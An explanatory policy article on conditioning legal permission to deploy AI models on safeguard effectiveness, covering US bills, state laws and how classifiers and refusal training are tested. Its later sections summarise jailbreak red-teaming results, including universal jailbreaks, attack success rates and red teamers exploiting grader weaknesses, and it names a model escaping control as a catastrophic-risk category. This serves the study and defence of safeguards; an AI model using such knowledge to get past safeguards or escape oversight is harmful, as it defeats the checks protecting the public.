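# Conditioning legal permission to deploy AI on demonstrated safeguard effectiveness

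## What it means to make permission depend on safeguards

In AI regulation, conditional permission means that a model may legally be deployed only while stated safeguards demonstrably work. A safeguard is any measure that stops people from misusing the model's capabilities. This approach suits capabilities that help many people but would let a few of them do serious harm.

Software security offers an example. On 9 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a model that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), finds and exploits software flaws better than "all but the most skilled human security experts". Anthropic gave one version with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, to a small number of organisations that defend important software. It released the other, Claude Fable 5, to the public with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that inspect requests and outputs and block those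 that look dangerous. If someone asks Fable 5 for help breaking into a network, an older, weaker model answers instead. In early data from Anthropic, more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch. Anthropic had withheld a similar model from the public in April because it lacked strong enough safeguards, less than three months before the June release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

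Anthropic decided all this itself. Under a conditional permission, the decision would be only partly its own, because the company could not lawfully offer the public version unless the classifiers worked well enough.

### The four parts of the rule

A rule of this kind needs a trigger, which is the fact about a model or its developer that makes the rule apply. The trigger might be a capability, the amount of computing used in training, or the developer's revenue. For Fable 5 the natural trigger is a capability. Plenty of software already finds flaws, so the relevant measure is uplift, or how much a model adds to what a user could already do with other tools. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, argued that a capability should count as dangerous only if access to it makes harm significantly more likely than it would be without the model.

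A developer or regulator then measures how well the safeguards work, usually by bringing in a red team, people or automated systems that try to defeat a safeguard before real attackers do. They look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, and above all for a universal jailbreak, which unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of outside testing on Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak. The model also refused every harmful one-off request from an external partner, both with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

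Somebody still has to decide whether those results reach the pass mark, meaning the level that counts as good enough. Anthropic applied its own pass mark and judged the safeguards "robust enough for a general release". Under a conditional permission, a legislature or regulator would set the pass mark, or would at least have the final say on whether the developer had reached it.

The remaining part of the rule is a consequence for failing, without which the rest would only be advice. Before release, the developer has to hold the model back or improve the safeguards. After release, the developer can abruptly lose a permission it already had. For example, Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for nearly three weeks in June 2026 after a reported jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls.

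### Kinds of safeguard, and how they fail

Developers stack several kinds of safeguard so that an attack that gets past one may still fail at another, an approach they call defence in depth. Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests, while classifiers work from outside the model. Access checks control who gets which version. Anthropic says on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page that it offers the model only to organisations it has vetted. For monitoring afterwards, Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly because some attacks show up only as a pattern across many requests. In 2024 Anthropic also described a procedure for rapidly retraining its classifiers against newly discovered jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists similar safeguards and adds sandboxing, which means running a model in a closed-off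 environment.

A classifier can miss a dangerous request or block a harmless one (a false positive), and developers trade one error against the other. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, so that a minor jailbreak gives an attacker access only to requests within that margin. A narrow jailbreak may extract one particular harmful behaviour, but universal jailbreaks are the serious worry. Anthropic concedes that preventing them completely is probably impossible, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch the attacker before anyone uses them at scale. Some danger, called residual risk, therefore remains with every safeguard in place, and setting a pass mark in effect means deciding how much of it the public should bear.

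All of this assumes a hosted model, which runs on computers controlled by the developer or its partners and receives requests from customers. The developer of a hosted model can replace a classifier, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters (the weights) for anyone to download, run and alter. Someone who runs a private copy can leave out the classifiers, and the developer has no logs to monitor. The effects of refusal training are part of the published weights, but anyone who downloads them can change the model's behaviour by training it further (fine-tuning).

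Fine-tuning can be cheap. Anderljung and colleagues cite Stanford researchers who in 2023 spent less than $600 fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA model to try to recreate ChatGPT. Weights are also hard to take back once released. Meta gave LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied, but within a week users had posted them on several websites. Whether any safeguard can survive once anyone can download and fine-tune a model's weights is still a research question, and a rule that works for hosted models may not work for these.

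### Four other ways to regulate the same model

A legislature could ban models with the dangerous capability, which would remove the need to test safeguards but would also block legitimate uses, because attackers and defenders rely on the same skill. Anthropic, for example, wants Fable 5's classifiers to tell apart uses ranging from ransomware to debugging. Between these is work such as penetration testing, where professionals attack a client's systems with permission. Anthropic blocks this for now, until it has better ways of knowing who is asking. A ban on the capability could not distinguish between these uses or between users.

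Disclosure rules are much weaker. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act all require large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, as Anthropic (2026) noted when it revised its own. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to match the Californian and European requirements. Publication lets outsiders see what a company has promised and complain if it falls short. But under a rule that requires only disclosure, a developer could accurately describe weak safeguards and release the model anyway. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group, objected in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* in mid-2026 that no law in force required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk.

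Under liability, a developer can release a model without permission but must pay for harm afterwards. This has an advantage over conditional permission, because a court examines one event that has already happened and nobody has to predict how well a safeguard will work. Liability works best where the victim can trace the harm to the model and the developer can afford the damages. For an engineered pathogen or an attack on a power grid, compensation is a poor substitute for prevention. Anderljung and colleagues similarly distinguished penalties, which come after a breach, from a licence, which a developer needs beforehand.

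A government could also license the company. Banks in the EU need authorisation to operate, and supervisors can revoke it. Anderljung and colleagues observed that an AI regime could license "either the activity or the entity". A company licence would depend on important factors such as protection against theft and incident handling, but it would not distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5. Both came from the same company on the same day, used the same underlying model and differed only in their safeguards.

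Each of the four can be combined with a condition on safeguards. A licensed company could need separate permission for each model and still be sued for harm it caused.

### Why a regulator might want the condition, and what it assumes

The main attraction of conditional permission is that the public keeps most of a model's benefit. Some is lost because safeguards restrict legitimate uses and take computing power. Fable 5 launched with most biology and chemistry requests going to a weaker model, so a biologist without special access got little from the new model in that field. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported a computing overhead of about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring.

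Making permission depend on safeguards also shifts the burden of proof to the developer. A regulator ordinarily has to show that a product is dangerous to get it off the market, but here the developer has to show that its safeguards work. This seems reasonable, since the developer holds the model, the usage records and much of the expertise. It also gives the developer a reason to spend money on safeguards. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards in the month before Fable 5 launched, when its own public statements were the only constraint on the release. A legal condition ought to be at least as strong an incentive, though it might also lead companies to build safeguards that do well on the official test and less well elsewhere.

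This approach only works if people can measure effectiveness. Even judging whether a model is risky enough to trigger the safeguard requirement is difficult. Anthropic found that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the same tests do not establish that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to help settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are out by the time they finish. OpenAI has a related problem with safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) treats them as an aspiration and acknowledges how hard it is to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

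A test result is also useful only if the safeguard stays effective for some time after the test, and its effectiveness can change for several reasons. Attackers invent new jailbreaks. Users also find ways to make a model more capable after release, for instance by connecting it to other software, so a safeguard may have to cover capabilities its testers didn't know about. For this reason, Anderljung and colleagues suggested repeating a light version of the risk assessment about every three months.

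The baseline also changes, sometimes in a way that lowers the assessed risk. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software vulnerability. If a jailbreak had made a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, it would have been rated serious on Anthropic's draft severity scale. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A pass mark based on uplift can therefore become easier or harder to meet even if nobody changes the model or its safeguards.

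### Where the idea came from

Anderljung and colleagues published the white paper in July 2023. Its two dozen authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They discussed a licence for widely deploying the most capable models, which would be "granted and sustained" if the developer demonstrated compliance with safety standards. They compared it to the rule that companies may sell medicines only after proper testing.

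They also sketched how assessed risk could determine the terms of release. A model with no severe risks would need no special restrictions, and one that left testers notably uncertain would need careful monitoring, perhaps for a year. If a developer could not reduce severe risks with enough confidence, it should not deploy the model at all. Permission would depend on safeguards when a model had some severe risks and some safe uses. Their example was an assistant that can help create vaccines but could also, without significant safeguards, predict which pathogens would escape vaccine immunity. For such a model, they wanted measures such as identity checks on customers, restrictions on fine-tuning and close monitoring, along with a rigorous assessment of whether the safeguards were reliable. They thought licensing could be excessive for the models of 2023, and warned that good evaluation methods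 did not yet exist and that regulation could entrench the biggest companies.

Companies put a private version into practice first. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, built on "if-then" commitments to apply stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain capability level, such as being able to assist in making biological weapons. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it was the first framework of its kind and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ruled out deploying a model that reached its "High" capability threshold until the associated risks were "sufficiently minimized". An internal group reviewed the evidence and assessed the residual risk, and OpenAI's leadership could accept or reject its advice. These frameworks had all four parts, but the company that wanted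 to release the model also chose the trigger, ran the tests and decided what counted as sufficient.

By late 2026 these promises were still in place, but in altered form. In February, Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause but kept its existing protections. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, and in September it placed its Astra model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and required stronger safeguards for it. Anthropic explained that a developer that pauses to build safeguards while its rivals continue may just give them the lead. Both companies had already left themselves room for this, Anthropic in a footnote and OpenAI in a clause that let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause. A law that held every developer to the same condition would remove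 the excuse of competition, at least among the companies it covered.

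## How laws and bills write the condition

The United States has no such law yet, but Congress has several drafts of one. At the start of December 2026, Hashim, Irwin and Ford counted three serious bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. A fourth text, which Anthropic had been showing privately to lawmakers, leaked in October. The four differ most over whether a developer needs government approval before release or can go ahead unless the government finds grounds to stop it.

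### Approval first, or a power to stop

The MONITOR Act is the clearest case of conditional permission. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, under which a developer could not release an advanced model without approval. Private bodies called independent verification organisations would carry out the evaluations. Schiff had argued in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), that making all AI companies accept independent monitors would require legislation.

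Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, federal evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before the company deployed it to customers or its own staff. The model would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three bills. It puts the burden of proof on the developer. Maloy, its only Republican sponsor, said that AI companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

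The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let developers release a model without anyone's approval, under the text introduced in July 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). That text would require larger developers to publish a safety framework and hire auditors, and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model by emergency order. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill, which *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) lists as H.R. 9925. Trahan has since revised it, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Hashim and colleagues call the revision the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

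Anthropic's draft would make it harder still for the government to intervene. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for the order instead of issuing it itself, according to Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026). Anthropic confirmed the draft was its own and said it contained policies the company had advocated since June.

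| Proposal | Who tests | What the developer needs before release | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval | The government, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | A model that meets government-set standards | The Commerce Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Licensed verification organisations, for the biggest developers | A report on the model; for larger developers, also a published framework and a registration | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
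| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standard to meet | The government, if the model is dangerous |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | No approval | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |

### What brings a model under the rule

The July FRONTIER text defines a frontier model as one whose developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it, including any later fine-tuning by that developer. The developer's duties increase with its revenue and spending on AI development. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model no later than when it deploys the model, and must tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, must also publish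 and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit and register with the Commerce Department. Only a "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, must hire a licensed verification organisation.

Computing power is a practical trigger because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before anyone has tested the model. However, it is a poor proxy for danger, and the July text makes the problem worse. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, even though these are a reason to lower the thresholds, since they let developers train equally capable models with less computing power. Congress would have to pass another law to cover a dangerous model trained with fewer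 than 10²⁶ operations.

The money thresholds also leave a gap. A company with $4 billion in revenue could build a model as dangerous as any on the market and never need a licensed verifier. The sponsors wanted narrow coverage. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, expresses hope that companies will build new technologies instead of "navigating unnecessary federal red tape". Emergency orders would still reach every developer of a frontier model, whatever its revenue.

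The definition of catastrophic risk is a second filter. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. A jailbreak that helps thousands of people commit small frauds would not qualify, however much they stole in total, unless the frauds could count as one incident.

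The definition also contains a version of the uplift test, and its wording could cause disputes. Help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available". A separate exclusion covers information that is already public, but only if people can find it somewhere other than in another foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose AI model). If a free open-weight model already gives out the same weapons advice, a developer could argue that the advice is publicly available, so its own model adds nothing. The government could reply that the exclusion deliberately leaves out advice from other AI models. The developer's reading, unlike the government's, would let one company's careless release lower the standard for everyone else.

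### A standard without a number

Once the bill applies, a very large developer's safeguards must achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The July text defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of each. This is somewhat like a pass mark, but the bill gives no figure for it. The bill's only figures are for operations, dollars, days and casualties, and none of them measures how well a safeguard works.

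The test weighs a model's total benefit against its total risk, but for a safeguard it is usually more useful to compare the risk it removes with what it costs. Suppose a model has $20 billion of expected benefits and a 10% chance of contributing to a $1 billion disaster. The expected loss is $100 million, so on a simple reading the model passes easily. It would still pass if the developer had failed to install a cheap classifier that could have cut the chance to 1%. A more useful model can also pass with weaker safeguards. The developer is well placed to estimate the benefits, but has every reason to overstate them.

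The verification organisations would have to turn this standard into tests. To get a licence, an organisation must submit a plan that sets out its benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the Under Secretary must find every element adequate. The FRONTIER Act could therefore lead to numerical pass marks, but private verifiers would set them in their plans, and two verifiers might use different ones. The Under Secretary can write minimum requirements for assessments, which might narrow the differences. Verifiers also have a reason to be careful, because the Under Secretary must revoke an organisation's licence if models it verified turn out to fall short, unless the organisation had caught the problem and the developer failed to fix it adequately.

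The consequences for a developer that fails are mild. The verifier reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about any recommendations, and the verifier has another seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The developer must then send the government a summary that includes this opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the verifier's report. It risks a fine of up to $1 million a day for skipping these steps or misrepresenting what it has done, but the verification section sets no fine for declining to follow the recommendations. Developers could still face some substantive obligations, because the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and the Attorney General could seek fines from a developer that broke its own framework.

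The SAFE AI Act would leave the pass mark to later rules, which would bind developers. Hashim and colleagues report that it would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to keep within limits on how fast capabilities grow. By contrast, according to Hashim, Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only a new act of Congress could set a pass mark. Evaluators would not need a licence either, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete on being cheap and undemanding.

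Leaving the number to later rules is defensible, because developers and testers find new attacks faster than Congress can amend a statute. But the July FRONTIER text delegates measurement to private organisations, sets only a general standard, and provides no direct penalty for missing it. The main risk for a developer that fell badly short would be the emergency power.

### Who has to prove the danger, and by when

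Under the July text, the Commerce Secretary can issue an emergency order against a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The text defines this as any "present or impending catastrophic risk", and it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material one. Read literally, the definition requires the risk to exist now but does not require the disaster to be close. A court might well require more urgency, since otherwise "imminent" would add very little to the definition. If the court did not, the Secretary could suspend a model that a verifier had just passed, because a model whose benefits outweigh a material risk still carries that risk.

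The Secretary can also make a restriction depend on whether specified safeguards are present. For example, an order could forbid a company from offering a model to the public unless a certain classifier is running, which would make permission for that one model conditional. Each order must state the criteria for lifting it and, where a fix is possible, describe the fix. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets the criteria.

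The government bears the burden of proof throughout, which gives up one of the main attractions of conditional permission. The Secretary first issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To extend the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and must include written reasons. Each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at the time.

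The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in effect, and cannot issue another provisional order against substantially the same activity without materially different facts. If the department spent 46 days on a hard technical question, the provisional order would lapse and the developer could put the unchanged model back on sale. While an order is in effect, violations can cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully breaks the order faces up to 10 years in prison.

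Anthropic's draft uses similar thresholds of harm but gives the government much less power. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, so the judge mostly checks the Secretary's reasoning. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge would decide every question afresh, "without deference" to Commerce or the independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. According to Hashim, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't also tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The developer could presumably keep selling the model until the court ruled.

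Prior approval reverses the effect of delay, because the developer cannot deploy until the regulator approves. Legislators can limit the wait by letting the developer deploy if the regulator misses a deadline, but then a slow regulator no longer protects the public. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found this weakness in one blueprint. Under that blueprint, CAISI would test models before release but could not block them, and developers could release their models if CAISI was late. The paper says such a gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

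All of these schemes also take time to start. Hashim and colleagues call time the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. Under the July FRONTIER text, Commerce would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, and the biggest developers would have until a year after the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. That also adds up to about 18 months, or longer if Commerce were slow to issue the first licence. In 2026, Anthropic took less than three months to go from withholding a Mythos-class model to selling one to the public.

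### What developers must already do

State laws mostly require disclosure. Illinois's SB 315, now law, is similar to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. According to IAPP's *A View from DC*, the three state frameworks also cover incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They cap a developer's total liability for incidents at $1 million to $3 million, a very small amount for a company with billions in revenue. None of these provisions makes release depend on how well the safeguards work.

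California came close to enacting a law that made permission to release a model conditional on its safeguards and risk. SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53, would have required developers to put reasonable safeguards in place before releasing a model, with third-party audits. According to a legislative analysis, *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), it would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee model development. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, though he agreed with its author that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state legislators then shifted towards transparency, partly in response to the controversy.

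The EU also lets developers that sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI decide for themselves, before release, whether the residual risk is acceptable. This requires more than disclosure, because a signatory has to reach a conclusion and act on it. But a company that wants to release its model sets its own threshold for acceptable risk, as Anthropic and OpenAI do under their voluntary frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around this kind of regulation, in which developers implement and publish safety frameworks.

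Federal policy is less clear. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provided for voluntary government access to certain frontier models before release. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, the final order shortened the access period from 90 days in earlier drafts to 30, and expressly rejected mandatory licensing or preclearance. Six months later, however, Hashim and colleagues wrote that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. They also reported that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If they are right about the practice, developers already face something close to prior approval, without the written findings, hearings and time limits that a statute could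 provide.

The July FRONTIER text would have changed this at both the federal and state levels. It would have made emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That might have ruled out using export controls against Fable 5 in June, depending on the government's reasons. The text would also have displaced state law. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the intended targets. But the clause would also have stopped states from requiring any certification or approval, on catastrophic-risk grounds, as a condition of releasing a model, so no state could have passed its own version of the MONITOR Act.

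Opinion on whether federal law should override state AI laws shifted quickly. In July, Bullock (2026) argued in *Congress Should Do Something* that the June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act was the best federal framework yet proposed, but would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law. A September Senate draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it included the same kind of override, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By December, none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws. Anthropic's October draft did, and it would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. After the draft leaked, Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that this language was "not precise enough" and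 said the company would revise it.

### The argument over prior approval

OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models before the politics turned against regulation, as CSIS recounts. The practical objection is that a regulator may not be able to do the work. The Commerce Secretary created CAISI, and the June draft would give it a statutory basis, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Such an agency would have to test every frontier release, which takes skills that the companies themselves find hard to hire. The best reply is that there are very few companies to oversee. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that the government could assess them faster and more independently than a private industry of assessors built from scratch. This reply depends on Congress funding the staff, and it weakens as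 more companies reach the frontier.

Delay can do harm even when the regulator is competent. If a model is unusually good at finding software flaws, defenders cannot use it during review, while attackers may have something similar from a developer outside the law's reach. Regulators could reduce this harm by approving a model in stages. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders can apply to particular users, purposes or channels of access, and a licensing law could allow approvals to be limited in the same way. Vetted defenders would get the model early while testing of the public version continued, much as Anthropic arranged for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. For hosted models, this seems to answer most of the objection about delay, as long as the regulator can vet the early users quickly.

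Requiring approval could also entrench the biggest companies, as Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023. Large developers can afford lawyers, auditors and a few idle months, while a start-up may run out of money. The FRONTIER Act's revenue thresholds address this by putting the heaviest duties on companies that are already very large, but they therefore leave smaller developers of dangerous models with lighter oversight. A trigger based on capability would avoid that gap, but any newcomer that built a dangerous model would bear the full cost of approval. That burden is probably justified for the few models that could cause a catastrophe, and a legislature could reduce it by offering small developers free government testing.

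Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, said the June draft's auditing and data-sharing requirements could endanger trade secrets, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. AI safety groups replied that having no outside verifiers was the greater risk. The July text addresses much of Hedger's concern. It lets developers impose reasonable security protocols and confidentiality requirements on verifiers, and redact trade secrets from what they publish. Verifiers' subcontractors must also meet confidentiality requirements.

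Another objection is that a licensing law could restrict publishing. In the July text, "deploying" a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, so releasing the weights counts. A licensing law with the same definition would require developers to get permission before publishing their own work. Researchers and small companies that build on published weights would lose access to any model refused permission. The computing threshold would reduce this harm by limiting the requirement to the largest models. A mistaken approval would also be much harder to correct for published weights than for a hosted model.

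Finally, a government could refuse permission for bad reasons. Hashim reads Anthropic's draft as the work of a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch" and now trying to protect itself. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic fears government rules aimed at itself more than a government unable to enforce rules on everyone. The July FRONTIER text includes protections against abuse that are less drastic than a court petition. It requires the Secretary to give reasons, notify Congress of each order within three days and publish final orders. But except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, so a company unfairly singled out by an official could lose up to 45 days of sales before a judge looked at the case.

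## How safeguard effectiveness is measured

Most of the bills let a regulator or private verifiers choose the tests. These tests could measure how many attacks succeed, how much effort a jailbreak takes, how much harm the worst jailbreak allows, how quickly the developer fixes it, or how many harmless requests the safeguards block. No single measure is enough; for example, a model that refused every request would stop every attack but would also block all legitimate use.

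### Attack success on a fixed test set

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that obtain the blocked behaviour. A tester collects a set of jailbreak attempts, runs them against the model and counts the successes. The test is easy to repeat, so it suits comparisons between successive versions of a safeguard.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a test at Anthropic of two classifiers, one trained to screen requests and the other to screen the model's answers as it produced them. An AI system generated the training examples from written rules about permitted and forbidden content related to chemical weapons. The researchers then tried 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data. 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its ordinary safety training, and fewer than 5% succeeded with the classifiers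 running. The classifiers also raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

These rates depend heavily on which attempts are included. The researchers had removed attempts that failed even against a model without safeguards, which raises the starting rate. When they instead sampled attempts by human red teamers, only about 14% succeeded against a safety-trained model without classifiers, and an earlier, stricter pair of classifiers cut that to 0.5%. The rates also depend on the questions. Of ten target questions, the red teamers got a substantial answer to the easiest in more than 30 reports and to the hardest in only four. A required attack success rate would therefore mean little unless the rule also controlled the test set.

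Measuring effectiveness also requires deciding what counts as a successful attack. Sharma and colleagues used an AI grader that compared each answer with what an unrestricted model would give. They concluded that their most successful red teamers had mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading, so some "successes" were probably not very useful to an attacker. Jailbreaks can also make the model worse at the task, so an attacker may get a wrong answer without knowing it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another.

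A fixed test set also becomes less informative as safeguards improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model's classifiers reached the ceiling on a test of how many harmful cyber requests they flag, so the test can now detect a decline but not an improvement.

The biggest problem is that real attackers adapt and repeat whatever works. A 1% success rate might come from a hundred unrelated flukes in 10,000 attempts, or from a single technique that works every time, which is far worse. Anthropic partly addresses this by using another AI model as the attacker. The attacker can call the protected model up to 400 times, learns when the safeguards have blocked it, and can change its approach. An automated check confirms whether it achieved its goal. On this test, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

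### The effort needed to find a universal jailbreak

Testers can instead measure how long a skilled person needs to find a universal jailbreak. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, has the clearest figures. It compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. The second system took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak, roughly 40 times the effort. AISI had still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

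The improvement was also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, reported that jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI attributed the differences between developers mostly to the effort they put into safeguards. It found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. The Decoder reported that in 2026 AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. A single figure for each model would not show most of this variation.

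Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack its classifiers. In the 2025 study, 183 active red teamers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400) attacking a prototype. They submitted 113 reports, and none obtained even half the detail of an unrestricted model on all ten target questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The improved classifiers raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, but they were a different system, which these red teamers never attacked. The two results together therefore don't show that a usable product survived thousands of hours of human attack.

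Cunningham and colleagues came closer to showing that. They found weaknesses in the older design and built three successors. The first used a single classifier that read each answer alongside the request. The second used a classifier that needed little compute to screen everything, and a better one to examine what the first flagged. In the final version, a detector that needed very little compute monitored the main model's internal activity and passed about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. In the table, a jailbreak is high-risk if it obtained at least half the detail of an unrestricted model on more than five of eight target questions.

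| System | Red-team queries | High-risk jailbreaks found | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final version uses roughly 40 times less compute than the single classifier, which is an impressive reduction, but the evidence on robustness is weaker. Its lead over the two previous versions rests on a handful of discoveries, and the questions and payments changed partway through.

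Total red-teaming hours are also easy to misread. Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, but the person who found its one high-risk jailbreak needed only 30. A thousand hours shared among many people consists mostly of early attempts and can't replace one expert working for months. Paid volunteers found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage version, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Similarly, the UK institute made progress on Fable 5 where bounty hunters had found nothing.

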